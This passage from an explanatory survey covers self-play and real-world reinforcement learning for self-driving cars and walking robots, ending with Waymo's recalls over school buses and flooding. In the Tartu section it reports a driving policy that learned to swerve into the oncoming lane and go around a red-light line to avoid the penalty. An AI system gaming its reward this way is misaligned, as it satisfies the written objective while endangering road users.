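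Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also examined every collision on nuPlan and Waymax. They did not blame their policy for any of the 15 on nuPlan. In nine of those, either another road user appeared inside the car's outline or sensor noise made the collision unavoidable. Of the 187 on Waymax, they considered five avoidable and the policy's fault. A team judging its own policy may be lenient, but faulty scenes do explain many collisions, because Waymax registers a collision in 0.61% of scenes even when the car exactly repeats what the human driver did.

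### What "17.5 years between incidents" measures

Gigaflow's best-known result is that its policy drives for an average of 17.5 years, or more than three million kilometres, between incidents, defined as collisions or departures from the road. All of this driving took place in a modified version of the training simulator.

The modifications made the driving easier. The team put 50 vehicles in each world, all controlled by the same policy with its inputs set for careful driving. They removed the random disturbances to the cars' motion, made the traffic lights work normally, and had the policy make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. Each car also treated vehicles as 10 centimetres larger on every side, which left a margin for error. The result shows that many careful copies of one policy can share the roads for a very long time without colliding, which is useful in a traffic simulator.

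That result is much weaker evidence about driving among unfamiliar drivers. The 44,097 Waymax scenes last eight seconds each, or 98 hours in total, and even by the team's own count the policy caused an avoidable collision about every 20 hours. Those scenes have unusually many merges, turns and pedestrians, and some of the other cars behaved erratically, so the 20-hour figure doesn't estimate everyday driving either. But the gap between 20 hours and 17.5 years shows that the result depends strongly on who else is on the road.

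Cusumano-Towner and colleagues note for reference that American drivers travel about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash. The comparison can't show that the policy is safer than a person, because the human figure comes from real traffic, with bad weather, drunk drivers and objects that nobody saw in time. The team says that claims about the physical world have to wait until someone transfers such a policy to real cars.

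### A smaller attempt in Tartu

Sisask and colleagues tried to build a similar system at the University of Tartu in Estonia, aiming eventually to drive a real car in the city. They used PufferDrive, an open-source simulator that also represents traffic as objects and includes a PPO training program. According to *Pictura* (Yin, Ramzi and colleagues, 2026), the released version of PufferDrive lacks several of Gigaflow's features, so anyone reproducing Gigaflow has to add them.

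The Tartu team loaded a detailed map of the city with 436 kilometres of lanes and trained two networks for 8 to 10 days each on one GPU. The simpler network, Deep Sets, went through 630 years of driving, while the Transformer, which needs more computation per decision, went through only 57 in the same time. Early policies took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage, so the team limited the tyres' grip. They also varied the response to steering and acceleration by up to 10%, without including the variation in the policy's input. Policies trained without this variation steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no real progress there, much as walking robots fail when their motors differ from the simulated ones.

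| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system | Tartu, Deep Sets | Tartu, Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes | 93 | 90 | 30 | 29 |
| CARLA, LAV routes | 99 | 92 | 27 | 17 |
| CARLA, Longest6 routes | 92 | 83 | 18 | 23 |
| Waymax | 99.2 | 94.3 | 93.6 | 96.4 |

The very low CARLA scores combine several kinds of fault. CARLA multiplies the share of the route a car completes by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. On the first set of routes, the Transformer completed 84% of the distance, but infractions cut its score to 29. Few of those infractions were collisions. Over all three sets, the Transformer hit other vehicles about as often as Gigaflow did.

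Some of the infractions count only because CARLA and the Tartu simulator define the rules differently. The team watched 110 red-light violations and estimates that in 84% of them the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA penalises a car that isn't yet fully inside the junction at that moment, but training penalised only touching the line while the light was red. If the same share applies to the first set of routes, excluding these cases would lower the Transformer's red-light violation rate from 2.20 to about 0.35, still far above Gigaflow's 0.01.

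The remaining 16% come from a flaw in the reward. In the training simulator, a red light is a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction. The policy learned to swing into the oncoming lane, drive around the end of the line and enter the junction without a penalty. Longer training may not remove this behaviour, because it scores well under the reward as written. Sisask and colleagues suggest adding a penalty for driving through the junction on red. They can't explain why Gigaflow, which as far as they know modelled the lights in much the same way, hardly ever ran a red light.

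The missed stop signs are partly deliberate. The Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs, which are much more common there, so the team treated them all as yield signs and didn't penalize the car for driving past them. Of 117 violations in CARLA, 62% happened when the car had nobody to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the other 14%, it didn't stop and caused a dangerous situation.

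Yet the policy hadn't learned to yield at the signs either. In 63 staged encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road, there were no crashes, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of them. When the team hid the stop lines from the policy, the outcome changed in only one encounter. Two copies of a policy can avoid each other by following their own convention, and the reward doesn't favour the one in the traffic code. At crossings, the policy stopped for 39% of waiting pedestrians.

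The remaining gap with Gigaflow may be due to scale. The Transformer had less than a hundredth of Gigaflow's experience, and both Tartu networks are about a tenth of the size of Gigaflow's. On Waymax, the Transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes, five times as often as Gigaflow, frequently because it drove too close to other vehicles. The Deep Sets network collided in 4.32% of scenes despite having more than ten times the Transformer's practice, so network design matters as well as the amount of practice. Sisask and colleagues consider the collision and off-road rates too high for real roads. They propose training larger networks for longer, along with better rewards or some human driving data.

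### From lists of objects to camera images

Gigaflow and the Tartu policies receive a list of nearby road users, which no sensor on a real car provides. Rendering realistic camera images for billions of steps would be far too slow. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) avoid this by using Gigapixel, an extension of PufferDrive that draws the view from each car in simple shapes, with boxes for vehicles and pedestrians, thin strips for lane markings, and small spheres for traffic lights. One GPU produces about 50,000 steps a second with these images.

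That is still too slow for reinforcement learning with a large vision network, so Gigapixel uses a privileged teacher, as the work on walking robots did. The teacher is a small network that receives the list of objects and learns by self-play with PPO for 25 billion steps, as in Gigaflow. The student receives only the drawn images and outputs a path for the next few seconds. During its training, copies of the student drive all the cars. In each situation they get into, the teacher takes over in a parallel simulation, and the student learns to output the path the teacher drives. The student therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes, and its training took 150 million steps. In a comparison using a smaller network, copying the teacher reached a given score in about 3,000 times fewer steps than learning directly from rewards and images.

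The last stage adapts the student to real cameras. The team reconstructed the positions of the objects in many real photographs taken from a car, and drew each scene in Gigapixel's style. They froze the part of the network that plans the path and retrained the part that processes images until a photograph produced nearly the same internal signals as the matching drawing. Without this matching, one student's score in a later test fell from 33.2 to 18.5.

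Rowe and colleagues tested the results on two benchmarks that use real camera data. HUGSIM rebuilds real streets from recordings so that the view changes as the car moves. NAVSIM-v2 doesn't simulate continuous driving, but evaluates short planned paths from both the recorded position and displaced ones. Both scores run from 0 to 100.

| Network | Training | HUGSIM | NAVSIM-v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs one path | Imitation of human drivers | 20.7 | 25.5 |
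| Outputs one path | Gigapixel | 33.2 | 29.5 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Imitation of human drivers | 35.7 | 48.3 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Imitation, plus simulated recovery data | 38.1 | 54.7 |
| Chooses among 64 paths | Gigapixel | 38.5 | 50.1 |

Gigapixel beat plain imitation in every pairing, by a wide margin for the simpler network and a narrow one for the better network. Its HUGSIM score was the best of all the systems compared, but even this policy completed only half of each route on average. On the hardest scenes, where other cars try to cause a crash, it did worse than the imitating network (21.6 against 32.5). The imitating network drove fast and often outran those cars, while the Gigapixel policy gave way and got stuck. In collisions, the Gigapixel policy was going at 2 metres per second on average and the imitating network at 5.3.

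The students never copied a human driver's path, but human-driven cars had recorded the photographs and the street scenes in which training began. *TerraTransfer* (2026), which also uses a self-play teacher to train a camera-based driver, needs less recorded data for the teacher. It takes only the road layout from nuPlan's maps and generates all the traffic.

It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from self-play. With the simpler network, imitating the teacher's recorded drives scored 18.6 on HUGSIM. Letting one student car practise and correct its own mistakes raised this to 30.1, and having students drive all the cars raised it to 33.2. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a teacher trained with up to ten copies of itself to one that was the only learner in the traffic. The two performed about equally well across six tests, with no consistent advantage for self-play. Practice in a world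 that responds to the car may therefore matter more than who controls the other vehicles.

Yin and colleagues, most of whom work at the car-parts maker Valeo, object to using privileged teachers. A teacher with a complete list of objects brakes for a pedestrian hidden behind a van, and a student that copies it learns to brake for no visible reason. They trained a policy called Alberti by self-play directly on simple drawn images, for 50 billion steps and about 35 million kilometres. When they deleted a fully hidden road user from a scene, Alberti behaved the same, but a policy with the full list behaved differently. Alberti also approached blind corners more slowly, whether or not a car was coming.

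This caution made Alberti perform worse on the training maps. It collided more often than a comparable policy with object data (a rate of 0.060 against 0.037) and ran more red lights, which cover only a few pixels in its small images. But on road layouts from real recordings, Alberti had the fewest collisions. Yin and colleagues have not yet connected it to real cameras.

### On physical cars

Published tests on full-size cars are much more modest than the simulated results. In *Sim2Real-AD*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) used a policy trained in CARLA to drive a Ford E-Transit van in Madison, Wisconsin. The policy had learned among CARLA's own traffic, without self-play, in about 1.6 million steps, or less than a day of driving at 20 steps a second. On the van, software converted the image from one front camera into a rough overhead map like the one in the simulator, and a conventional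 controller carried out the curve and speed the policy chose. Setup took about 35 minutes and required no real-world training data.

On 23 December 2025, the team staged three situations on two streets and ran each 20 times. The van followed another vehicle in 18 trials, got past a parked obstacle in 16 and dealt correctly with a stop sign in 15. A safety driver intervened in four of the stop-sign trials. The software limited speed to 15 km/h, and the van mostly drove at 4 to 11 km/h. With the same van and software, a second policy with a simpler reward succeeded in only 14, 5 and 2 trials, so what the policy had learned in simulation made a large difference on the road.

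With only 20 trials, 18 successes are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 68% to 99%. The situations in the road test were also easier than the simulated ones. On longer routes in CARLA, switching to the kind of camera map and controls used on the van cut the policy's success rate from 57% to 27%, and in simulated towns where it hadn't trained, it succeeded at most 10% of the time. Huang and colleagues call the road test a proof of concept and attribute the failures in new towns to training in only one town.

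Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, drove a real car faster. Their policy steers a virtual car with very simple physics, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow about a tenth of a second behind, so the policy never has to handle real tyres or road surfaces. If the real car drops too far back, the virtual one waits for it. On a closed test area of the University of the Bundeswehr Munich, the car followed a prescribed 1.9-kilometre route at up to about 40 km/h. It stayed within 3 centimetres of the virtual car's path on average, with a maximum error of 18.5 centimetres at the start. This suggests that ordinary control engineering can handle much of the physics of normal driving. There was no traffic, so the test didn't involve decisions about other road users, which self-play is supposed to teach.

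The evidence on self-play in real vehicles comes from companies. Plus (2026), a developer of self-driving trucks, says self-play lets its SuperDrive system rehearse difficult negotiations with other drivers millions of times. A separate safety layer checks planned paths for collisions before the truck follows one. In Techtime's *Mobileye Develops a “Social Intelligence” Layer for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Mobileye co-founder Amnon Shashua says the company has turned reinforcement learning with many interacting drivers into a finished product. Shuttles with Mobileye's driving system began public testing in Hamburg in mid-2026, according to Ride AI's *Mobileye CEO To Step Down*, but it is unclear whether they use a planner trained this way. As of December 2026, there appear to be no published figures from public roads, such as distance per collision or per intervention, for any policy trained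 by self-play.

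## The case for learning on the real machine

A policy that learns on the machine it will control has no sim-to-real gap. Its data come from the real motors, ground and sensors, and if a part wears out, further practice can adjust the policy. The difficulty is that the machine fails many times while learning. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a Minitaur robot that learned to walk without a simulator, and explains that falls quickly damage the robot, so it must learn from little data.

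In 2018 the Minitaur robot needed about two hours of practice to learn to walk. Ha, Xu and colleagues then trained the same model of robot on flat ground, a soft mattress and a doormat with crevices (*Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*, 2020). In 2022 Smith and colleagues trained a robot with more joints to walk in 20 minutes, and they present this as evidence against the view that walking robots have to train in simulation. In 2025 another robot needed eight minutes of practice.

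### Learning more from each transition

The simplest way to reduce the practice a robot needs is to reuse stored transitions more often. SAC normally updates its critic once for every new transition. In *A Walk in the Park*, Smith and colleagues raised this to 20.

With more updates, the critic's overestimates also build on each other more easily, and a few minutes of data do little to correct them. In simulated tests, SAC with 20 updates still needed about 30,000 transitions to reach the target speed. Training a group of critics and using the lowest estimate from a few of them cut this by about 5,000, and normalising the signals inside the critic cut it by even more. Several other ways of restraining the critic also helped, so Smith and colleagues credit restraint in general rather than any one method.

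The updates also have to be fast, because the robot takes a new action every 0.05 seconds. The team used a laptop to run 20 critic updates and a policy update in each interval. Their best version in PyTorch, a standard software library, would have allowed only 7.5 actions per second instead of 20.

In *Gait in Eight*, Bohlinger, Kinzel and colleagues (2025) avoided most of this computing by using CrossQ, a variant of SAC. CrossQ normalises the critic's signals across current and next states together, and it learns efficiently with a single update per transition. In simulation, it found a good gait after one minute of training time, about a fifth of the time the algorithm from *A Walk in the Park* needed. The reduced computing also let the real robot act 40 times a second.

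Heavy reuse of the first few minutes of data can make a network lose the ability to learn from new data. In *Grow Your Limits*, Smith, Cao and Levine (2023) therefore reset their networks to random weights from time to time but kept the stored transitions, so that the reset networks could relearn from everything the robot had done so far.

### Learning a model of the robot

Another way to reduce the practice a robot needs is to train a network to predict what the robot will do next, and then try out actions on the network. This network, called a world model, is also a simulator, but it learns from the robot's own data instead of using an engineer's equations.

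Yang, Caluwaerts and colleagues (2019), in *Data Efficient Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, trained a model of the Minitaur that predicts how its state changes over the next 6 milliseconds. To look further ahead, the program feeds each prediction back into the model, which lets small errors build up. The team therefore trained the model to be accurate over 20 steps in a row. A planner, rather than a policy network, chose the robot's actions. It tried 400 action sequences on the model, each 450 milliseconds long, then sampled new ones close to the best. It did this five times for each plan and replanned every 72 milliseconds.

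The Minitaur learned to walk on flat ground in 36 episodes of 7.5 seconds:

36 × 7.5 = 270 seconds, or 4.5 minutes.

Setting up and resetting the robot brought this to about ten minutes, and the whole process, including model training, took less than an hour. The robot reached 0.66 metres per second. With a different reward, the same model let it walk backwards and turn without any new data. In simulated comparisons, PPO needed nearly 1,000 times as much data to do as well, and SAC at least ten times as much.

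*DayDreamer* (Wu, Escontrela and colleagues, 2022) used a world model to train a policy. The model compresses the sensor readings into a short code and predicts the codes and rewards that follow each action. The policy practises on thousands of predicted sequences at once, each 16 steps (0.8 seconds) long, and a critic estimates the rewards beyond that.

The team started a real Unitree A1 on its back, indoors, with no simulator. It rolled over within five minutes and could stand 20 minutes later. After about an hour it was walking with a pronking gait, in which all four legs push off together. The robot had to get up by itself as part of the task, so people only moved it when it reached the edge of the training area. The team then knocked it over repeatedly with a pole, and within ten more minutes it had learned to withstand light pushes and to roll back onto its feet after hard ones. SAC,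 with the same small amount of data, learned to roll over but not to stand. However, the graph of the robot's progress shows a single run, which gives little evidence of how reliably the method works.

### Limiting what the robot may try

If a robot with 12 joints can move each of them anywhere, most of its early attempts will end in a fall. Nearly all of these teams therefore limited how their robots could move. Yang and colleagues built in a rhythm that made the Minitaur step on the spot, and the planner only adjusted that rhythm. When they tried to collect data without it, the motors overheated and the jerky movements damaged the motor mounts, so the team had to stop collecting data.

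Smith and colleagues kept each of the A1's joints within about 11 or 23 degrees of a default pose, depending on the joint. Their simulated robot made no progress without these limits. With the limits in place, the real A1 learned to walk from scratch on each of five surfaces: foam mats, a mattress, thick bark mulch, a lawn and a hiking trail. Each run took about 20 minutes and used about 17 minutes of data. On the mats, the robot was inching forward after five minutes. After ten it took large steps but lost its balance, and after fifteen it had settled on a more cautious gait. On the mulch, it learned to kick its front legs free of the bark. When it fell, it stood up using a policy that an earlier project had trained on a million steps of simulated data.

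The resulting gait was slow, with a top speed below 0.1 metres per second according to Smith, Cao and Levine. When they ran the same method on a newer robot, the Unitree Go1, for about 80 minutes, it reached 0.44 metres per second and then stopped improving. It levelled off at a similar speed in simulation, so the limits were probably holding it back. But when the team removed the limits, the real robot moved too violently for them to collect even a small amount of data.

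They widened the limits gradually. A second network predicts the robot's next state, and as long as its predictions are accurate, the permitted range grows a little with every step. If the error gets too large, the range shrinks by a tenth and then starts growing again. This lets the robot try a wider range of movements on familiar ground and restricts it when conditions change.

The Go1 reached 0.62 metres per second this way, and it took proper steps, whereas the restricted robot had dragged its feet. According to *Grow Your Limits*, it also crossed grass and a slippery ramp about twice as fast as the restricted robot, and a mattress almost four times as fast. When the team locked one thigh joint, the restricted policy coped much better at first, but the new policy caught up with further training. Smith, Cao and Levine acknowledge that their gaits are still worse than the best ones trained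 in simulation. They add that their method reduces falls but doesn't try to prevent them all, which may be a more serious problem for larger robots.

### A few seconds of demonstration

A robot can also learn by copying demonstrations. For *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) made one or two five-second recordings of a real Unitree Go2 for each way of walking. Policies trained only on these recordings walked forwards, backwards and sideways on flat ground, and the team also tested them on bricks and grass. Target speeds went up to 1 metre per second.

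Ordinary imitation learning failed on the same data. It trains the network to repeat the recorded action in each recorded state, but a walking robot never returns to exactly the same state, so it has to correct small deviations. Walking is repetitive, so even five seconds of data contain several slightly different versions of each phase of the stride. Zhang and colleagues compared neighbouring states in the recordings to see how the actions differed. They then trained the network to represent two deviations similarly if they called for similar corrections.

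The five seconds cover only the data needed to copy an existing gait. The demonstrator was itself a policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the total excludes the experience it needed to find that gait.

### Counting falls

Falls use up training time as well as wearing down the robot. On the Go1, each fall took 5 to 10 seconds, in which the robot could have collected another 100 to 200 transitions. Bohlinger and colleagues are among the few of these teams that report how often their robots fell. They trained the HoneyBadger, a 12-kilogram four-legged robot, for 500 seconds per run, first in an office and then on outdoor cobblestones.

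In the office, a policy that set the joint angles directly fell 15 times and reached 0.85 metres per second. A policy that adjusted a built-in trotting rhythm fell 38 times and reached only 0.3, but it walked straighter. On the cobblestones, the first policy fell 19 times and reached 0.25 metres per second, while the second fell 39 times and reached 0.33. These runs took 17 to 30 minutes instead of eight, because people had to stand the robot up, turn it round at the edge of the area and deal with safety stops. Standard SAC with 20 updates per transition fell 43 times in the office and hardly moved forward.

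In the team's simulator, the policy with the trotting rhythm never fell. On the real robot, it kept triggering a safety stop for joints close to their limits, which caused many of its falls. A low number of falls doesn't always mean that a policy walks well. When the task was to walk in random directions, the policy that set the joint angles directly fell only six times, because it had learned to stand still.

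Humanoids fall much more easily, and the best count for them comes from simulation. Bohlinger and Peters ran all the STRIDE experiments in the MuJoCo simulator. To approximate hardware conditions, they gave each run up to 83 minutes of data from a single robot and designed a reward that a real robot could calculate from its own motion sensor.

Most rewards for walking depend on the robot's speed, which is hard to measure from on board. Yang and colleagues used a motion-capture system, and Smith, Cao and Levine mounted a tracking camera on the robot's neck. In *A Walk in the Park*, the built-in estimate was systematically too low. A motion sensor measures acceleration, so STRIDE's main reward is proportional to

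a × (2g − a) = g² − (a − g)²

where a is the robot's acceleration and g is the acceleration it needs to reach the commanded speed. The reward is highest when a equals g, and standing still (a = 0) earns exactly nothing. At a steady speed g is close to zero, so a second term rewards the robot for holding its estimated speed.

The full method, with stiff joints and mirrored data, cut falls from more than 2,000 per run to about 440, nearly all of which happened before the robot could walk. The results for each robot show how much each measure contributed. Times are averaged over the runs in which the robot learned to walk, and falls over all runs.

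| Setting | G1, minutes to walk | G1, falls | T1, minutes to walk | T1, falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 13 | 443 | 13 | 437 |
| Without mirrored data | 21 | 646 | 18 | 583 |
| Without stiff joints | 22 | 689 | 66 | 2,567 |
| Without either | 49 | 1,942 | 82 | 3,250 |
| Without either, but twice the updates | 30 | 855 | 53 | 2,108 |
| Without mirrored data, Minitaur-style rhythm | 20 | 628 | 18 | 579 |
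| One policy for both robots | 60 | 1,760 | never | 3,792 |

Adding a built-in stepping rhythm made almost no difference. Sharing one policy, and its data, between the two robots made learning slower.

In the settings where every run learned to walk, the robots fell 28 to 40 times a minute until they could walk. Falls were therefore roughly proportional to learning time, so an algorithm that needs half the data causes about half the falls. The HoneyBadger fell only two to five times a minute in its forward-walking runs with CrossQ, so humanoids remain much harder. Most of the STRIDE settings had only two runs per robot, and nobody has yet repeated the experiment on a physical G1 or T1.

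| Work | Robot | Practice | After a fall | Falls | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2019 | Real Minitaur | 4.5 minutes | Reset between episodes | No total given | 0.66 |
| Smith and colleagues, 2022 | Real A1 | 17 minutes | Ready-made policy | No total given | Under 0.1 |
| Wu and colleagues, 2022 | Real A1 | 1 hour | Learned to get up | No total given | 0.3 (target) |
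| *Grow Your Limits*, 2023 | Real Go1 | About 80 minutes | 5 to 10 seconds lost | No total given | 0.62 |
| Bohlinger and colleagues, 2025 | Real HoneyBadger | 8 minutes | People stood it up | 15 to 39 | 0.25 to 0.85 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | Real Go2 | 5 to 10 seconds of recordings | No trials in training | None in training | 0.5 to 1.0 (targets) |
| Bohlinger and Peters, 2026 | Simulated G1 and T1 | 12 to 14 minutes | Simulator reset | About 440 | 0.48 |

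### A car on a private road

In *Learning to Drive in a Day*, Kendall, Hawke and colleagues (2018) trained a Renault Twizy, a small two-seat electric car, to follow a lane on 250 metres of private road. The policy received the image from one camera, the speed and the steering angle, and chose a new steering angle and a target speed. The reward was forward speed, and an episode ended when the safety driver took over or the car exceeded 10 km/h. The critic therefore learned to predict roughly how far the car would get before the next takeover.

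After each episode, the driver steered the car back to the centre of the lane while the onboard computer updated the networks. The better of two versions first compressed each image with a separate network. It learned in 11 episodes, which took 15 minutes and covered 195.5 metres, and then drove the whole road without the driver taking over. The version that worked from raw images needed 35 episodes and 37 minutes, and the driver had to take over once in the test. A car that drove straight needed 11 takeovers, so the task required steering.

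The algorithm treated each takeover by the driver as a failure, and none of these failures was a crash. The driver took over once the car had left its lane and couldn't recover. This method works only if a person can see the failure coming and has time to prevent it. A car travels less than 3 metres in a second at 10 km/h, but about 28 metres at 100 km/h. The policy also can't learn from a takeover whether the car would have hit anything, or how badly.

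The car learned nothing about other road users either. When another driver wanted to use the road, the team could cancel the episode and restore the networks to their earlier state. To learn about traffic by trial and error, the car would have had to make mistakes around other drivers.

Kendall and colleagues also point out that takeovers become rarer as the policy improves, which weakens the training signal. During training, the Twizy averaged about 18 metres per episode, or more than 50 failures per kilometre. A car that needs help once every 10,000 kilometres has to drive that far for each failure it can learn from. Efficient algorithms can reduce a small robot's falls to a number it can survive, but even a few crashes with pedestrians would be unacceptable.

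### Infants and learner drivers

People learn to walk and drive in the real world, and infants fall a lot while learning to walk. In *How Do You Learn to Walk?* (Adolph, Cole and colleagues, 2012), infants aged 12 to 19 months averaged 2,368 steps and 17 falls an hour during free play, or one fall every 139 steps. At that rate, an infant would take about 26 hours to fall as many times as a STRIDE robot does in its 15 minutes of practice. But infants practise for much longer, and even one hour of such play a day would add up to about 430,000 steps and 3,100 falls in six months.

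Infants also learn more than a steady gait on one surface. In *Evaluating Robots Like Human Infants*, Crowley, Cole and colleagues (2025) tested Cassie, a simulated two-legged robot, on the slopes, drop-offs, gaps and narrow bridges that psychologists use with infants. After several months of ordinary walking, infants slow down and adjust their steps before they reach such an obstacle, even if that kind of obstacle is new to them. Cassie did best on each obstacle when it had trained on that obstacle alone, and it hardly changed speed before reaching it. The comparison is a little unfair, because Cassie's reward penalised any departure from the commanded speed.

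Infants can also fall without much harm because they are small, slow and close to the ground, which makes the impacts mild. Crowley and colleagues note that a real Cassie robot would have needed repairs after some of the falls and jumps that the simulated one went through.

The best-known comparison for driving comes from Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, who said in an interview for the book *Architects of Intelligence* that a person can learn to drive in 15 hours without crashing, whereas a car using the reinforcement learning of the time would have to "drive off cliffs 10,000 times" first. In NYU's *Yann LeCun on reinforcement learning, deep learning & self driving*, he calls the accidents that such practice would cause one of the main obstacles to fully autonomous driving. In his essay *Learning From Observation*, he says that learning to drive takes people 20 hours of practice,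 imitation learning hundreds of thousands of hours and reinforcement learning millions.

The Twizy learned to follow an empty lane by trial and error without thousands of failures. For driving in traffic, LeCun's estimate seems too low, if anything. Gigaflow's trillion transitions come to about 83 million hours, roughly four million times as long as a 20-hour driving course.

But the 20 hours don't include the time the learner spent acquiring everything they already knew. A 17-year-old has been awake for about 100,000 hours, and has spent them learning to see, to move and to guess what other people will do. Unlike an untrained network, a person who has never driven knows that a car steered towards a cliff will go over the edge. Gigaflow's cars learned to avoid collisions at the blocked highway after about ten years of driving, or 83,000 hours. That is close to the learner's 100,000, though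 the totals aren't really comparable, because few of the learner's hours had to do with roads, and Gigaflow received a ready-made list of objects instead of having to learn to see. Still, much of the apparent gap depends on when the counting starts. A learner also has an instructor, who prevents some of the crashes.

The short training times for robots depend on prior knowledge too, but here the engineers supply it. They choose the default pose, the range of each joint and the reward, often in a simulator. Smith and colleagues used simulation to tune the joint controller and compare algorithms, with ten runs for each setting. Bohlinger and colleagues also compared algorithms in simulation, and Kendall and colleagues built a driving simulator to find the learning settings for the Twizy. The figures of 20 minutes, eight minutes and 11 episodes don't include the simulated failures in those tests.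 Wu and colleagues report using no simulator. Their robot needed an hour, with a reward that led it step by step from lying on its back to standing and then to walking.

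## The case that real road experience cannot be replaced

The Twizy learned on an empty lane, and Gigaflow's cars learned among copies of themselves, so neither had to deal with the people on real city streets. Some engineers think a car can learn certain things only by driving on those streets with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, runs driverless taxis in more than a dozen American cities. In August 2026 it published *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (about 320 million kilometres). The last lesson is that there is "no substitute for actual fully autonomous miles". The company argues that billions of miles in simulation or under human supervision are not enough, because driverless operation reveals new situations that "humans or simulations might unconsciously smooth over".

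A human supervisor prevents failures, as the Twizy's safety driver did. In simulation, a failure can stay hidden because the engineers left out the situation that would expose it. For example, if a simulated police officer always stays in view, the policy never has to remember an instruction from an officer who has gone out of view.

Waymo also uses simulation heavily. The same essay recommends closed-loop simulation, in which the traffic reacts to the car, to find and test some of the rarest events before a real car meets them. An automated reviewer called the Waymo Critic (not the value-estimating network described earlier) looks for bad driving in millions of road miles a week and in tens of billions of simulated miles. Waymo's simulated distance is therefore at least 50 times its driverless distance. When a problem turns up, the company collects the relevant data, retrains its models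 and checks them in simulation. Much of the work on problems found on the road therefore happens in the simulator.

Waymo also has a commercial reason to value driverless miles, since few competitors have many. In the same lesson, it dismisses the strategy of improving a driver-assistance system until it needs no driver, calling it a "false summit". The reports Waymo has had to make to regulators are better evidence.

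### Five recalls in a year

An American manufacturer that finds a safety defect files a recall report with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator. Waymo owns its cars, so it carries out a recall by changing their software or restricting where they drive.

| Defect | Report dated | Vehicles | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing stopped school buses | December 2025 | 3,067 | New software by 17 November 2025 |
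| Driving into flood water | May 2026 | 3,791 | Restrictions at first, final remedy in development |
| Entering freeway construction zones | July 2026 | 3,871 | New software by 29 June 2026 |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | November 2026 | 4,488 | Freeway driving suspended, final remedy in development |
| Misreading manual traffic control | November 2026 | 4,488 | New software by 6 November 2026 |

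A recall covers every car with the affected system, so these numbers measure the size of the fleet, not the number of failures. Reports differ on the November count. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives 4,488, covering the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report of 3,871. That is the figure from the earlier recall over construction zones, which covered only the fifth generation, so 4,488 is probably right.

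### School buses

American drivers have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025 NHTSA opened an investigation after a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around the front of it, close to children getting off.

Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars have a feature that keeps them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release on 20 August 2025 changed how the system predicts other road users' intentions. With the new predictions, a car that had stopped for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on. Waymo's engineers noticed in October that cars were passing buses more often, and by 17 November they had installed a fix on every affected car. The company knew of 12 citations and no collisions.

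The car had detected the bus and had a rule for it, so the error was in its decision. Waymo apparently hadn't foreseen how an old feature would behave when it received new predictions. Engineers can look for this kind of fault in simulation by running the same bus scenarios on every new release, provided that the simulated buses cause the same mistaken prediction.

Waymo said the update made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. But the school district in Austin, Texas, reported five more incidents that November. Some may have involved cars still waiting for the update, which took nearly two weeks to reach the whole fleet. The district had documented 19 violations by 24 November, according to *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from NHTSA to Waymo. The district asked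 Waymo to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, and Waymo refused.

An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). An empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan, a person who advises the cars from a distance, to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car passed the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

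The November fix stopped the software from deciding by itself to clear the road, but it would not have prevented a mistake caused by a person's wrong answer. This failure also fits Waymo's argument best, because the car might never have asked a remote assistant if a safety driver had been on board, and a simulator in which remote assistants always answer correctly would not have produced the mistake.

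On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo cars. Most of the school bus violations it had identified happened after Waymo said its fix was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The agency will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. It has not yet found that the fix failed, and the later incidents may have several causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted* (2026), a blog post based on the agency's document, adds that the total number of incidents is confidential. It also quotes Waymo as saying that its cars have received no citations around school buses since March. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because schools close for the summer and a citation requires somebody to record the violation.

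### A flooded road

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a speed limit of 40 mph (64 km/h). According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and kept going. Waymo says the defect might cause its cars to slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

The sensors worked here, but the car made the wrong decision. The company also knew that flooding was a risk. That same day it placed "additional" restrictions on driving where floods were likely, which suggests that it already had some. Slowing down is a reasonable response to a puddle, so the car may have had trouble judging when water is too deep, but Waymo left the cause field on the form blank.

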